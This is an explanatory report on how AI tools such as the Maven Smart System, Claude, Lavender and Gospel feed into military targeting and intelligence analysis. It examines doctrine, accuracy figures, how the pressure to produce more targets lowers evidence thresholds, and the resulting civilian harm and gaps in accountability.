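# AI in military targeting and intelligence analysis: pressure to find targets, opaque tools and accountability

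## How intelligence becomes an approved target

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, propose people and places to attack, and draft reports for the officials who decide. Most of this software is decision support, meaning that it gathers data and proposes or ranks options, but a person formally decides. Some of it now includes language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose. The main worry is that the output can end up confirming what its users or their superiors already expected, and that the people who check it may be unable to tell. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States and Israel, and much of it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

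The software feeds into a much older targeting process, where mistakes are either caught or missed. The United States has published its version of this process in detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the doctrine in six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of damage. Their *Target Development Standards* (2016), since replaced by a later edition, is a longer instruction for the staff who prepare targets. According to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting on internal documents, the Pentagon approved a newer doctrine in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The older texts are therefore a guide to how the process fits together, but some details may have changed.

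### One building, from image to folder

In a hypothetical case, a commander has orders to stop missile attacks on shipping. The staff break the enemy's missile force down into launchers, radars, fuel, storage and transport. Because storage is on the list, analysts look for storage sites. One of them, working through satellite images, sees a long, flat-roofed building beside a rail siding on the edge of a port town, with heavy trucks at its doors and a double fence around it.

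Campaigns probably have to be planned this way, but as a result the people looking at a building already know what they hope it is.

The finding becomes a record in the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's official store of target data. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The record holds an ID number, a name, approximate coordinates and a code for the building's function. If a compound has several functions, each is supposed to have its own record. One organisation controls the record, and an analyst elsewhere who notices a mistake has to send that organisation a change request, which its staff review.

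The next step is target development, the work of identifying, describing and documenting a person, place or object that forces might attack. Specialists known as targeteers open an electronic folder on the building. They describe it, state what it does for the enemy, and predict what would happen to the missile force without it. They also list its critical parts, the sensitive places nearby and the source reports they used, and attach images with the building's outline marked. A reviewer independent of the nomination then checks whether the folder meets the standard. If it does, the building becomes a candidate target.

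From this point on, most of the people involved are judging the folder. Few of them will study the building itself.

### Vetting and validation

In vetting, intelligence staff check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. Under the 2016 instruction, the command sends its request to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (foreign militaries), the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (imagery and maps) and the National Security Agency (intercepted communications). Each compares the folder with what it knows from its own work and votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. The agencies vote only on whether the building does what the folder claims. An agency abstains when it lacks the intelligence or expertise to check the claim, so a result with no objections may rest on fewer than four opinions.

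A sample folder in the instruction gives an example of what vetting can catch. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency concur, and the National Security Agency abstains. The imagery agency also concurs, but asks the targeteers to relabel an "Unidentified Area" on the graphic as a "Recreation Area" and list it among the places a strike might harm.

Validation checks whether attacking a vetted target would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. In most descriptions, operations staff run it with a military lawyer, who reviews the target under the law of war and the rules of engagement (a command's orders on when and how its forces may use force). The lawyer makes a recommendation, and the commander or a senior officer with delegated authority decides. The building in our example could then go on the joint target list, which carries no restrictions, or on the restricted list with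 a condition attached, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Validation happens when the building enters the plan and again when the command proposes to strike it.

The no-strike list is a separate register of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. A place can lose that protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect staff to update the list continuously. However, the list protects a place only after somebody has correctly recorded what the place is.

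### Decision, strike and damage assessment

Planners then match a weapon to the building, and certified staff measure the exact point of impact. Other trained staff estimate the collateral damage, the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the defense secretary or the president. The collateral damage estimate depends on what the folder says the building is. If the missile store closed two years ago and a furniture workshop has moved in, the staff may count the neighbours carefully but miss the people working inside.

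The commander is given much less information than the target folders contain. Targeteers condense each folder into a brief, and planners combine the briefs into a plan. The commander normally hears a summary of that plan and approves, rejects or amends a ranked list that gives each target one line.

Reviewers usually check targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, former military officials and unnamed sources told Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If something seems wrong, they can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes. The aircrew or missile unit then works from its orders, the target data and whatever its sensors show. Those sensors can confirm that the building is the one in the target folder, but it is much harder to see from the air whether it still holds missiles.

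After the strike, analysts estimate the physical damage, then whether the building can still perform its function, then how its loss has affected the missile force as a whole. Operations staff check whether the weapon worked as expected, and the two groups together recommend whether to strike again. All of these steps measure success against the description of the target in its folder. If that description is wrong, the error is more likely to surface in the separate assessment of collateral damage or in the news.

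### Prepared targets and targets found during operations

The building is a deliberate target, meaning staff knew about it in advance and prepared it. Dynamic targeting instead handles targets that come up during current operations, usually within the next 24 hours. Suppose a truck carrying a launcher pulls out of the building. Operators have to find it, fix its position, track it, choose a way to attack, engage it and assess the result, perhaps all before it reaches a tunnel. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons may do nearly all of this, with much shorter coordination and approval.

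The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of care to deliberate and dynamic targets, but allow staff to describe dynamic targets in less detail. They count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Deciding how much is enough is a matter of judgement and has to be done quickly.

The danger with the truck is haste, while the danger with the building is that the intelligence is out of date. Albergotti reports that the United States has compiled its target lists over decades, and Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains the one for Iran. The 2016 instruction provides some protection against outdated entries. Staff must revalidate target graphics every five years in normal planning, and as quickly as possible before operations in a crisis. Each command also sets a limit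 on how old the supporting intelligence may be, and a target whose intelligence passes that limit should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. Before that limit is reached, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a second vetting only when someone has observed a significant change in how the site is used, so a change that nobody notices would not prompt one.

### Why vetting is optional

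In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed commanders to skip vetting, the one step devoted to checking whether the intelligence is right, but advised against it and warned that skipping it might significantly increase the risk. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, pointed out that they also gave a more general warning in bold type that carelessness in target development can, in extreme cases, set back the United States and its allies strategically. The 2018 doctrine shifts the emphasis, making vetting an optional process that the commander starts, meant for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or a possible dual military and civilian use.

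Intelligence agencies do not vet every target because their capacity is limited. Under the 2016 rules, a routine vetting session covers about 20 targets and takes ten working days. An expedited session takes up to 48 hours and needs a written justification. A list of 1,000 buildings would need fifty sessions, which would take about two years if held one after another at the routine pace. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting everything would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the risky cases that need them most.

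That argument is reasonable as long as the commander can tell which cases are risky. A hospital next to a barracks is easy to spot, but the furniture workshop is not, because its file looks like that of any other missile store. The record is tidy, the function code is military, and nothing in the folder suggests a second use. Some of the errors that vetting is best placed to find are in files like this one, which show no sign of needing to be vetted.

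An unfavorable vetting vote does not stop a strike. The agencies' responses inform the commander about risk and uncertainty, but the commander keeps the authority to attack and responsibility for the attack. It is unclear whether the command used vetting before the 2026 Iran strikes, one of which hit a school in Minab, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

### From collection to finished intelligence

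The same satellite image can also go to an analyst who is writing for the defense secretary on whether the country is building up its missile stocks. Collectors have gathered images, informants' reports and intercepted calls, which specialists have translated and processed. The analyst weighs this material and drafts a judgement. Supervisors and colleagues review the draft, other agencies may comment, and the agency sends it out. The resulting assessment, written for decision-makers, is called finished intelligence to distinguish it from the raw reports and images it draws on. Nobody in this process approves an attack, but it overlaps with targeting because the target database also marks records that approved experts have validated as finished intelligence.

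In 2004, Congress required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to name someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. The office established its analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, in 2007, and the director approved them again in 2015 and 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

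Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, objectivity means that analysts must know their own assumptions, use techniques that expose bias, and consider contrary information and other explanations. They should also be willing to revise earlier judgements when new facts warrant it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and credit evidence for what one already believes, is a familiar obstacle. For example, an analyst who expects a missile delivery may mistake an ordinary truck for one. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes two mistaken US strikes in Afghanistan, in 2015 and 2021, partly to operators who read ambiguous information as proof of a legitimate target.

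Independence from political considerations means that analysts may not shape an assessment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy. Doing so to suit a policy or a leader's wishes is called politicization. Pherson and Pherson, writing on how to avoid it, quote the scholar Richard Betts's view that policy preferences must never determine intelligence conclusions. Officials may still choose what analysts assess, so a defense secretary can ask about missile stocks as long as the secretary's preferences don't influence the answer.

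The directive also sets nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, state how uncertain they are and why, and separate what a source reported from what they infer from it. They express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. A separate order, Directive 206, requires analysts to cite the reports behind their statements so that a reader with the right clearance can check them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also apply Directive 206 to target folders. In principle, a reviewer could therefore trace the words "missile store" to a particular image and notice that the image is six years old.

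Checking matters more when software wrote the text. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and Crootof notes that it affects even people whose job is to correct the machine. A citation helps only if the source exists and someone opens it. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air Force intelligence staff asks how anyone could verify that a language model's summaries meet Directive 203, since a model may invent sources and give different answers to identical inputs.

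## What AI systems do in analysis and targeting

Armed forces were using AI for three jobs before they adopted language models: recognising objects in images, combining data from many sources, and ranking targets and matching weapons to them. Language models added a fourth, drafting and summarising text. Each job has different inputs and can go wrong in different ways. The best-known American system, the Maven Smart System, puts all four on one screen, and news reports about "the AI" in the 2026 war against Iran often don't distinguish between them.

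### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who stared at video feeds all day and still missed a lot. Much of what the public knows about the project comes from a book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

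Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, brought in Google to build computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in pictures. He also wanted a digital map on which an officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and aim at it. Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 after its employees protested, so Cukor took the map idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Officials said at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that her reporting shows targeting was the intention.

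Palantir's map became the Maven Smart System, a platform that displays what computer-vision models detect alongside other information. "Maven" on its own still refers to the wider program, which includes those models, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS.

American officers supporting Ukraine used the Maven Smart System in 2022 to find Russian equipment. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was its largest test. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with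 its help in the first 24 hours. They struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

### Four functions and their errors

Take again the listed missile store that is now a furniture workshop.

Object recognition software takes a satellite image or video frame, draws a box around anything that resembles its training images and labels it, for example as "truck" or "launcher". It can miss or mislabel an object, and both errors become more common when the scene differs from the training images. Maven's early models in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so the boxes flickered as a model recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The models also marked far too many objects. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts quickly stopped using them, until the project sent someone to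 work beside the analysts and tune the display. In Ukraine, the models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, and the Americans pressed technology companies to retrain them overnight. Even a correct label can leave an object's purpose unclear, since the trucks outside our building would be labelled "truck" whether they carried missiles or furniture.

Data fusion adds the military's other data on a place, such as radar returns, intercepted communications, documents and database records, and puts it all on a single map. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts without such tools spent about 97 percent of their time gathering the data and 3 percent analysing it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older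 systems.

Fusion typically goes wrong by showing old and new information side by side, so that both look current. An officer who clicks on the building might see this morning's trucks next to a function code from six years ago. If two sources copied that code from the same old record, one mistake can look like two confirmations. Much simpler equipment has caused similar accidents. In Afghanistan in 2001, a device that US forces were using to call in a strike ran out of battery. When it came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own location, and the missile hit the American operators.

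To rank targets and match them to weapons, the software uses the list of targets and the position and condition of friendly forces. When an officer selects a target, the software compares available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, then proposes ranked options. The officer can order the strike from the same screen. Klare writes that commanders can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can use damage reports to produce a new list within minutes.

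A ranking carries over every mistake in the underlying list and can make some of them worse. If the furniture workshop were wrongly coded as a missile store, it would move towards the top because missile stores are a high priority. The ranking also doesn't show whether more strikes will win the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that these systems don't address that larger question at all.

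Text tools produce prose from documents, detections or a typed question. CSIS, which saw unpublished Palantir documentation, describes three in Maven: one analyses files that users upload, one provides interactive assistants, and one helps staff handle requests to share intelligence with allies. Such tools are known to invent facts, but they can also drop qualifiers, which is harder to notice. If a record reads "probable missile store, last confirmed 2020" and the summary reads "missile store", the reader has no reason to ask about the date.

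The four functions change how much of the work people do. In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson found that Maven's developers counted six points in the decision cycle involving a human. Computers were replacing people at three of these points, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike.

### What Claude did inside Maven

In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Palantir later connected Claude to Maven. Reports about Claude's role in Iran seem to contradict each other.

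Two unnamed people told the Washington Post that, during planning, "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (quoted in Reece, 2026). A week later The New York Times (2026), citing unnamed officials, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, describes Claude as an add-on that helps to synchronise the other modules and makes the system easier to operate, but does not directly recommend targets.

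These accounts are mostly compatible. The Post's sources were describing Maven with Claude built in, and Maven could already fuse data and assess damage before it included a language model. Their account doesn't imply that Claude picked out buildings in images. Manson told Bateman that language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a quick decision, not finding targets through computer vision. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told her, in a description CSIS repeats, that language models can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. Most likely, vision models and databases supplied the candidate targets, and Claude helped officers search, group and question them.

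When US officers passed locations to Ukraine in 2022, they called them "points of information", a term Manson describes as covering anything just short of the legal definition of a target. Central Command's spokesperson used a similar term, telling her that AI tools helped to generate "points of interest" in Iran. A place becomes a target only after staff have developed it, so officials could truthfully say that Claude created no targets even if it produced a list of buildings with coordinates.

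The Post's sources and Klare both describe the combined system as ranking targets by importance, but neither separates Claude's part from that of Palantir's own software, so Claude's role in the ranking is unclear. If officers asked Claude which sites mattered most, it influenced which folders they opened first, which is a real role in targeting even if other software and people had filled the folders. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, also lists evaluating whether an attack would be legal among the reported uses of AI in Iran. That would be a much more serious task for a language model than running an interface.

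The Pentagon has since ordered Claude's removal after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, and a Marine Corps colonel told Janes on March 20 that the Marines would not use it in Maven. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief then said that the replacement had already happened, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If he is right, that supports Defense One's view of Claude as an add-on, though Palantir has an interest in saying so.

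### The CIA's machine-written report

The CIA is using language models for work closer to an analyst's own. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said on April 9, 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement.

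Neither outlet identifies the report's subject or readers, or says whether an officer checked it before it went out. "No human involvement" may mean only that no person wrote the text, since somebody presumably chose the question and gave the software access to sources. "Intelligence report" could mean a digest of foreign news or a full assessment for the president, and the digest would be far easier for a language model to produce. For now, the milestone shows that the CIA is willing to produce reports this way, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works.

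Ellis said the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms within two years. They would flag trends, help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He said the coworkers would not do the thinking for analysts, but that is hard to reconcile with having them help draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and often the only part a busy official reads. An analyst who receives these judgments ready-made starts from the software's conclusion and has to find reasons to change it. If the same model also checks the draft against the standards, it may miss the same problem twice.

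The agency already has a tool called OSIRIS, which summarises open-source material such as news and answers analysts' questions about it. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, Ellis's plans raise practical questions about how analysts should source and validate AI-assisted work, how much confidence they should attach to it, and how they should tell readers which parts are human judgement. Analysts are still experimenting with the answers. An analyst may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for other people to validate the sources and approve the product. This creates an incentive to shorten the wait, even though much of the checking happens during it.

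### Recognition rates and speed

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old and vary widely with conditions. A week after combat trials began in late 2017, the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson's book puts the accuracy of the first generation of models below 30 percent, and at times below 10, in new terrain and uncertain conditions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Intercept.

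The best-known comparison of AI with human analysts comes from tests that Bloomberg reported, probably in 2023 or 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which relays the figures, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that Maven's success rate dropped elsewhere.

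These percentages don't show how many false positives there were, meaning things wrongly flagged as targets. A model might find 60 percent of the launchers in an area while also labeling dozens of ordinary trucks as launchers. Computer vision has improved a great deal since the tests, so 60 percent is probably a poor guide to what Maven could do in 2026.

Claims about the Iran war concern speed instead. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI was cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. The combined fiftyfold increase fits another figure from her book, reported by AI Directory, of a rise in some cases from under 100 targets a day to about 5,000. CSIS quotes an assessment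 of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff.

These numbers don't show whether a faster cell with fewer staff is more or less accurate. CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support this. The 1,000 targets of the first day are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many may have been on the existing target list for Iran long before the software ranked them. Manson told Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

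### Whether the tools reduce mistaken strikes

There are good reasons to expect these systems to help protect civilians. Analysts cannot spot a family in a courtyard in video they never watch, and the amount of unwatched material is vast. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Maven's map marks possible targets in yellow and schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, so an officer can see a protected place next to a target if somebody has recorded that place. The project's first breakthrough in Somalia came when an algorithm spotted a person whom no analyst had noticed hiding in bushes. Supporters also argue that investigators could trace a mistake more easily because the system tags every piece of data.

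But detecting an object is only the first step in identifying it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes the 2019 US raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. In a recognition test, this detection would count as a success because there was a vehicle on the road, even if everyone in it was a civilian, as Barakat's account indicates.

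Shabibi also looked for an effect across many strikes. Manson reported that Maven arrived at a US base in Somalia in December 2017, so the study compares Airwars' records from the two years before that date with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures. The last row shows deaths per strike.

| Somalia, alleged US strikes | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
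| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. That part of the finding is less certain because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a few incidents more or fewer would noticeably change the ratio.

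The table does not isolate the effect of AI, because other things changed too. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with and without it. According to Manson, the analysts in Somalia stopped using the first algorithms soon after receiving them, so Maven may have been on the base but little used for some of the "after" period.

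The looser rules could have caused the whole rise, and they could also have hidden a real improvement in accuracy. The study does support the narrower conclusion in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) that it gives no evidence for the advocates' claim that Maven reduced harm. It also shows why accuracy per strike is not enough to judge Maven's effect on civilians. Maven's purpose includes finding more targets faster, and a tool that made each strike somewhat safer could still lead to more civilian deaths if it doubled the number of strikes.

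Palantir, responding to questions about the study, said that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, is less sure that such technology protects civilians by default. He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that simply copies existing military tasks, he said, can speed up such errors. He thinks software could help prevent them, but that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

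## How a demand for more targets produces more wrong ones

A commander who runs short of targets can get more from the same software by accepting weaker evidence for each one. The added names are usually more likely to be wrong than those already on the list, so the error rate rises. The best-documented military case is Israel's war in Gaza, where intelligence officers have described accepting weaker evidence under pressure from their superiors. The Israeli military denies that its software picks targets at all.

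### From data to a list

Suppose an intelligence service wants to find the members of an armed group in a city. It gives a machine-learning program the records of people it already knows to be members. The program looks for characteristics, called features, that are more common among these people than among everyone else, and then scores each resident by how closely their records resemble those of the known members.

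In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described how to build a "target machine". *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, lists some of the features the book gives as examples, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn the scores into a list, because the scores alone don't determine where it should be. If scores run from 1 to 100, a cut-off of 90 gives a shorter list than a cut-off of 70. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as "Colonel Yoav", described this step in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University: "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

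### A worked example

In an invented example, an army screens 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. With a strict cut-off, the software finds 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Loosening the cut-off raises those figures to 95 percent and 3 percent.

| Invented example | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off | Names added by loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 1,800 | 1,900 | 100 |
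| Others wrongly flagged | 980 | 2,940 | 1,960 |
| Length of the list | 2,780 | 4,840 | 2,060 |
| Fighters as a share of the list | about 65% | about 39% | about 5% |

Even on the strict list, about one-third of the names are wrong, although the software wrongly flags only 1 percent of civilians. This is because the base rate, the share of a population that truly has the property being searched for, is only 2 percent. There are 49 civilians for every fighter, so a small error rate among civilians still produces many wrong names.

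The last column is the most worrying. Suppose the army has already struck everyone on the strict list and headquarters wants more targets tomorrow. Only the 2,060 added names are left, and about one in twenty is a fighter. An officer who remembers that the list was 65 percent right when it was tested would greatly overestimate how many of tomorrow's targets are fighters.

The error rate can also rise when the cut-off stays the same. If only 500 of the 100,000 people were fighters, perhaps because most of the fighters had left the district, the strict cut-off would flag 450 of them and 995 others. The share of fighters among those flagged would fall to about 31 percent. Civilians may also start to behave more like the examples. People who flee their homes change addresses and often phones, so a program that treats those changes as suspicious would score them higher.

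Whether a loose cut-off is reckless depends on how the army uses the list. If the list only tells analysts whose records to read first, a list that is 39 percent right could be very useful, because the share of fighters on it is about twenty times the share in the whole population. The analysts would need the time and authority to reject the 2,940 people wrongly listed. If the army instead treats the list as the decision, each of those people may be killed by mistake. Most of the dispute over the Israeli systems is about which of these uses the army made of them.

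### Lavender

Most of the public detail about Lavender comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who told Abraham they had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said it used mass surveillance data to rate almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

The demand for more targets came from a change of policy. In earlier wars, the officers said, senior commanders were the only people the army would attack in their homes, and staff built the case against each one by hand. After Hamas led the attack of October 7, 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army decided that it could attack any member of Hamas's military wing at home. That made tens of thousands of people potential targets, and the army had not been keeping track of the junior ones.

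About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found it had correctly identified links to Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then approved general use of the lists without requiring officers to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had flagged someone.

One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. He checked that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could rule out a woman whom the software had flagged by mistake or who was using a suspect's phone, but not a civilian man. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

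B. also said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at staff to bring them more. The investigation's best-known figure, 37,000 people marked as suspected militants, was the peak count, and B. said the number kept changing with "where you set the bar". It is not known how many of these potential targets the army attacked. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to return police officers and civil defence workers.

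The pressure affected later steps too. The army used tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", to alert officers when a man marked as a target entered his family's home. One source said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. The limit on civilian deaths was another cut-off. Two sources said the army at first allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made attacks difficult when whole families were at home, and then rose again. So if a name was wrong, an attack could kill a man who was not a militant, along with his family.

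Some of the officers defended the method. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that junior militants weren't worth an intelligence officer's time, so the army had to accept some mistakes. Grieving soldiers picking names by hand might well have done worse, but that doesn't justify lowering the cut-off to produce more targets on a quiet day.

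### What the 90 percent figure covers

Taken at face value, 90 percent accuracy means that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The true number was probably higher.

A random sample of several hundred names is enough to estimate the accuracy of the list it came from to within a few percentage points. But the list changed, and if B. is right that the army lowered the threshold when targets ran short, the result for an earlier list is weak evidence about the names that came later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, adds that there was no sign of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

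The size of the list is another reason to doubt the 90 percent figure. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people were militants, the list held about 33,300 of them. Israel estimated that Hamas had around 30,000 members in Gaza, so even with several thousand from Islamic Jihad, Lavender would have needed to find nearly every member of both groups. That seems unlikely, since Israel had not routinely tracked junior members. The figure probably fits a shorter list or a looser definition of membership.

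There is some evidence of a looser definition of a Hamas operative. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that its examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Training on their phone habits would raise the scores of other civilians with similar habits. The looser definition might also hide these errors, because a reviewer who counts any link to Hamas as correct would count a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

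The sample also measured only whether a person had links to Hamas, not whether the army had the right phone or house, or whether the man was at home when the bomb fell. Officers described all these kinds of mistakes, and each would add to the 10 percent.

### Gospel and the count of targets

The military's other well-known program, Habsora ("the Gospel"), deals with buildings. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which Abraham published in +972 Magazine in November 2023, reports that Habsora recommended sites to bomb, including the private homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the "machine" it used in the 2021 war generated 100 a day.

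A source who had worked in the army's targeting division, set up in 2019, said that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." This is close to a quota, even if nobody wrote down a number. Analysts judged this way get credit for adding a building to the list but not for taking one off.

The military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it attacked at most 6,231 in 51 days, about 120 a day. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value within a few weeks when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. AI is one plausible reason why it didn't run out in 2023. The army was also fighting a much larger ground war, which produces new targets, and it had widened the definition of a target. No public breakdown shows how many of the 15,000 came from Gospel.

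For buildings, the definition of a target may have mattered more than any score. In the first five days, the military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it struck as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers, banks and government offices. One source said staff were asked to look for high-rises where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. A former intelligence official said every building in Gaza had some connection to Hamas, so anyone who wanted to make a high-rise into a target could. If that is even roughly true, software that searched for any connection would record almost no false positives, but the people living on the other floors would be no safer.

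Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly pressed for more strikes himself. According to a Yedioth Ahronoth account relayed in Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), about 48 hours into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When he heard that the army didn't have that many approved targets, he reportedly said, "I don't care about targets", and told the army to bring down buildings.

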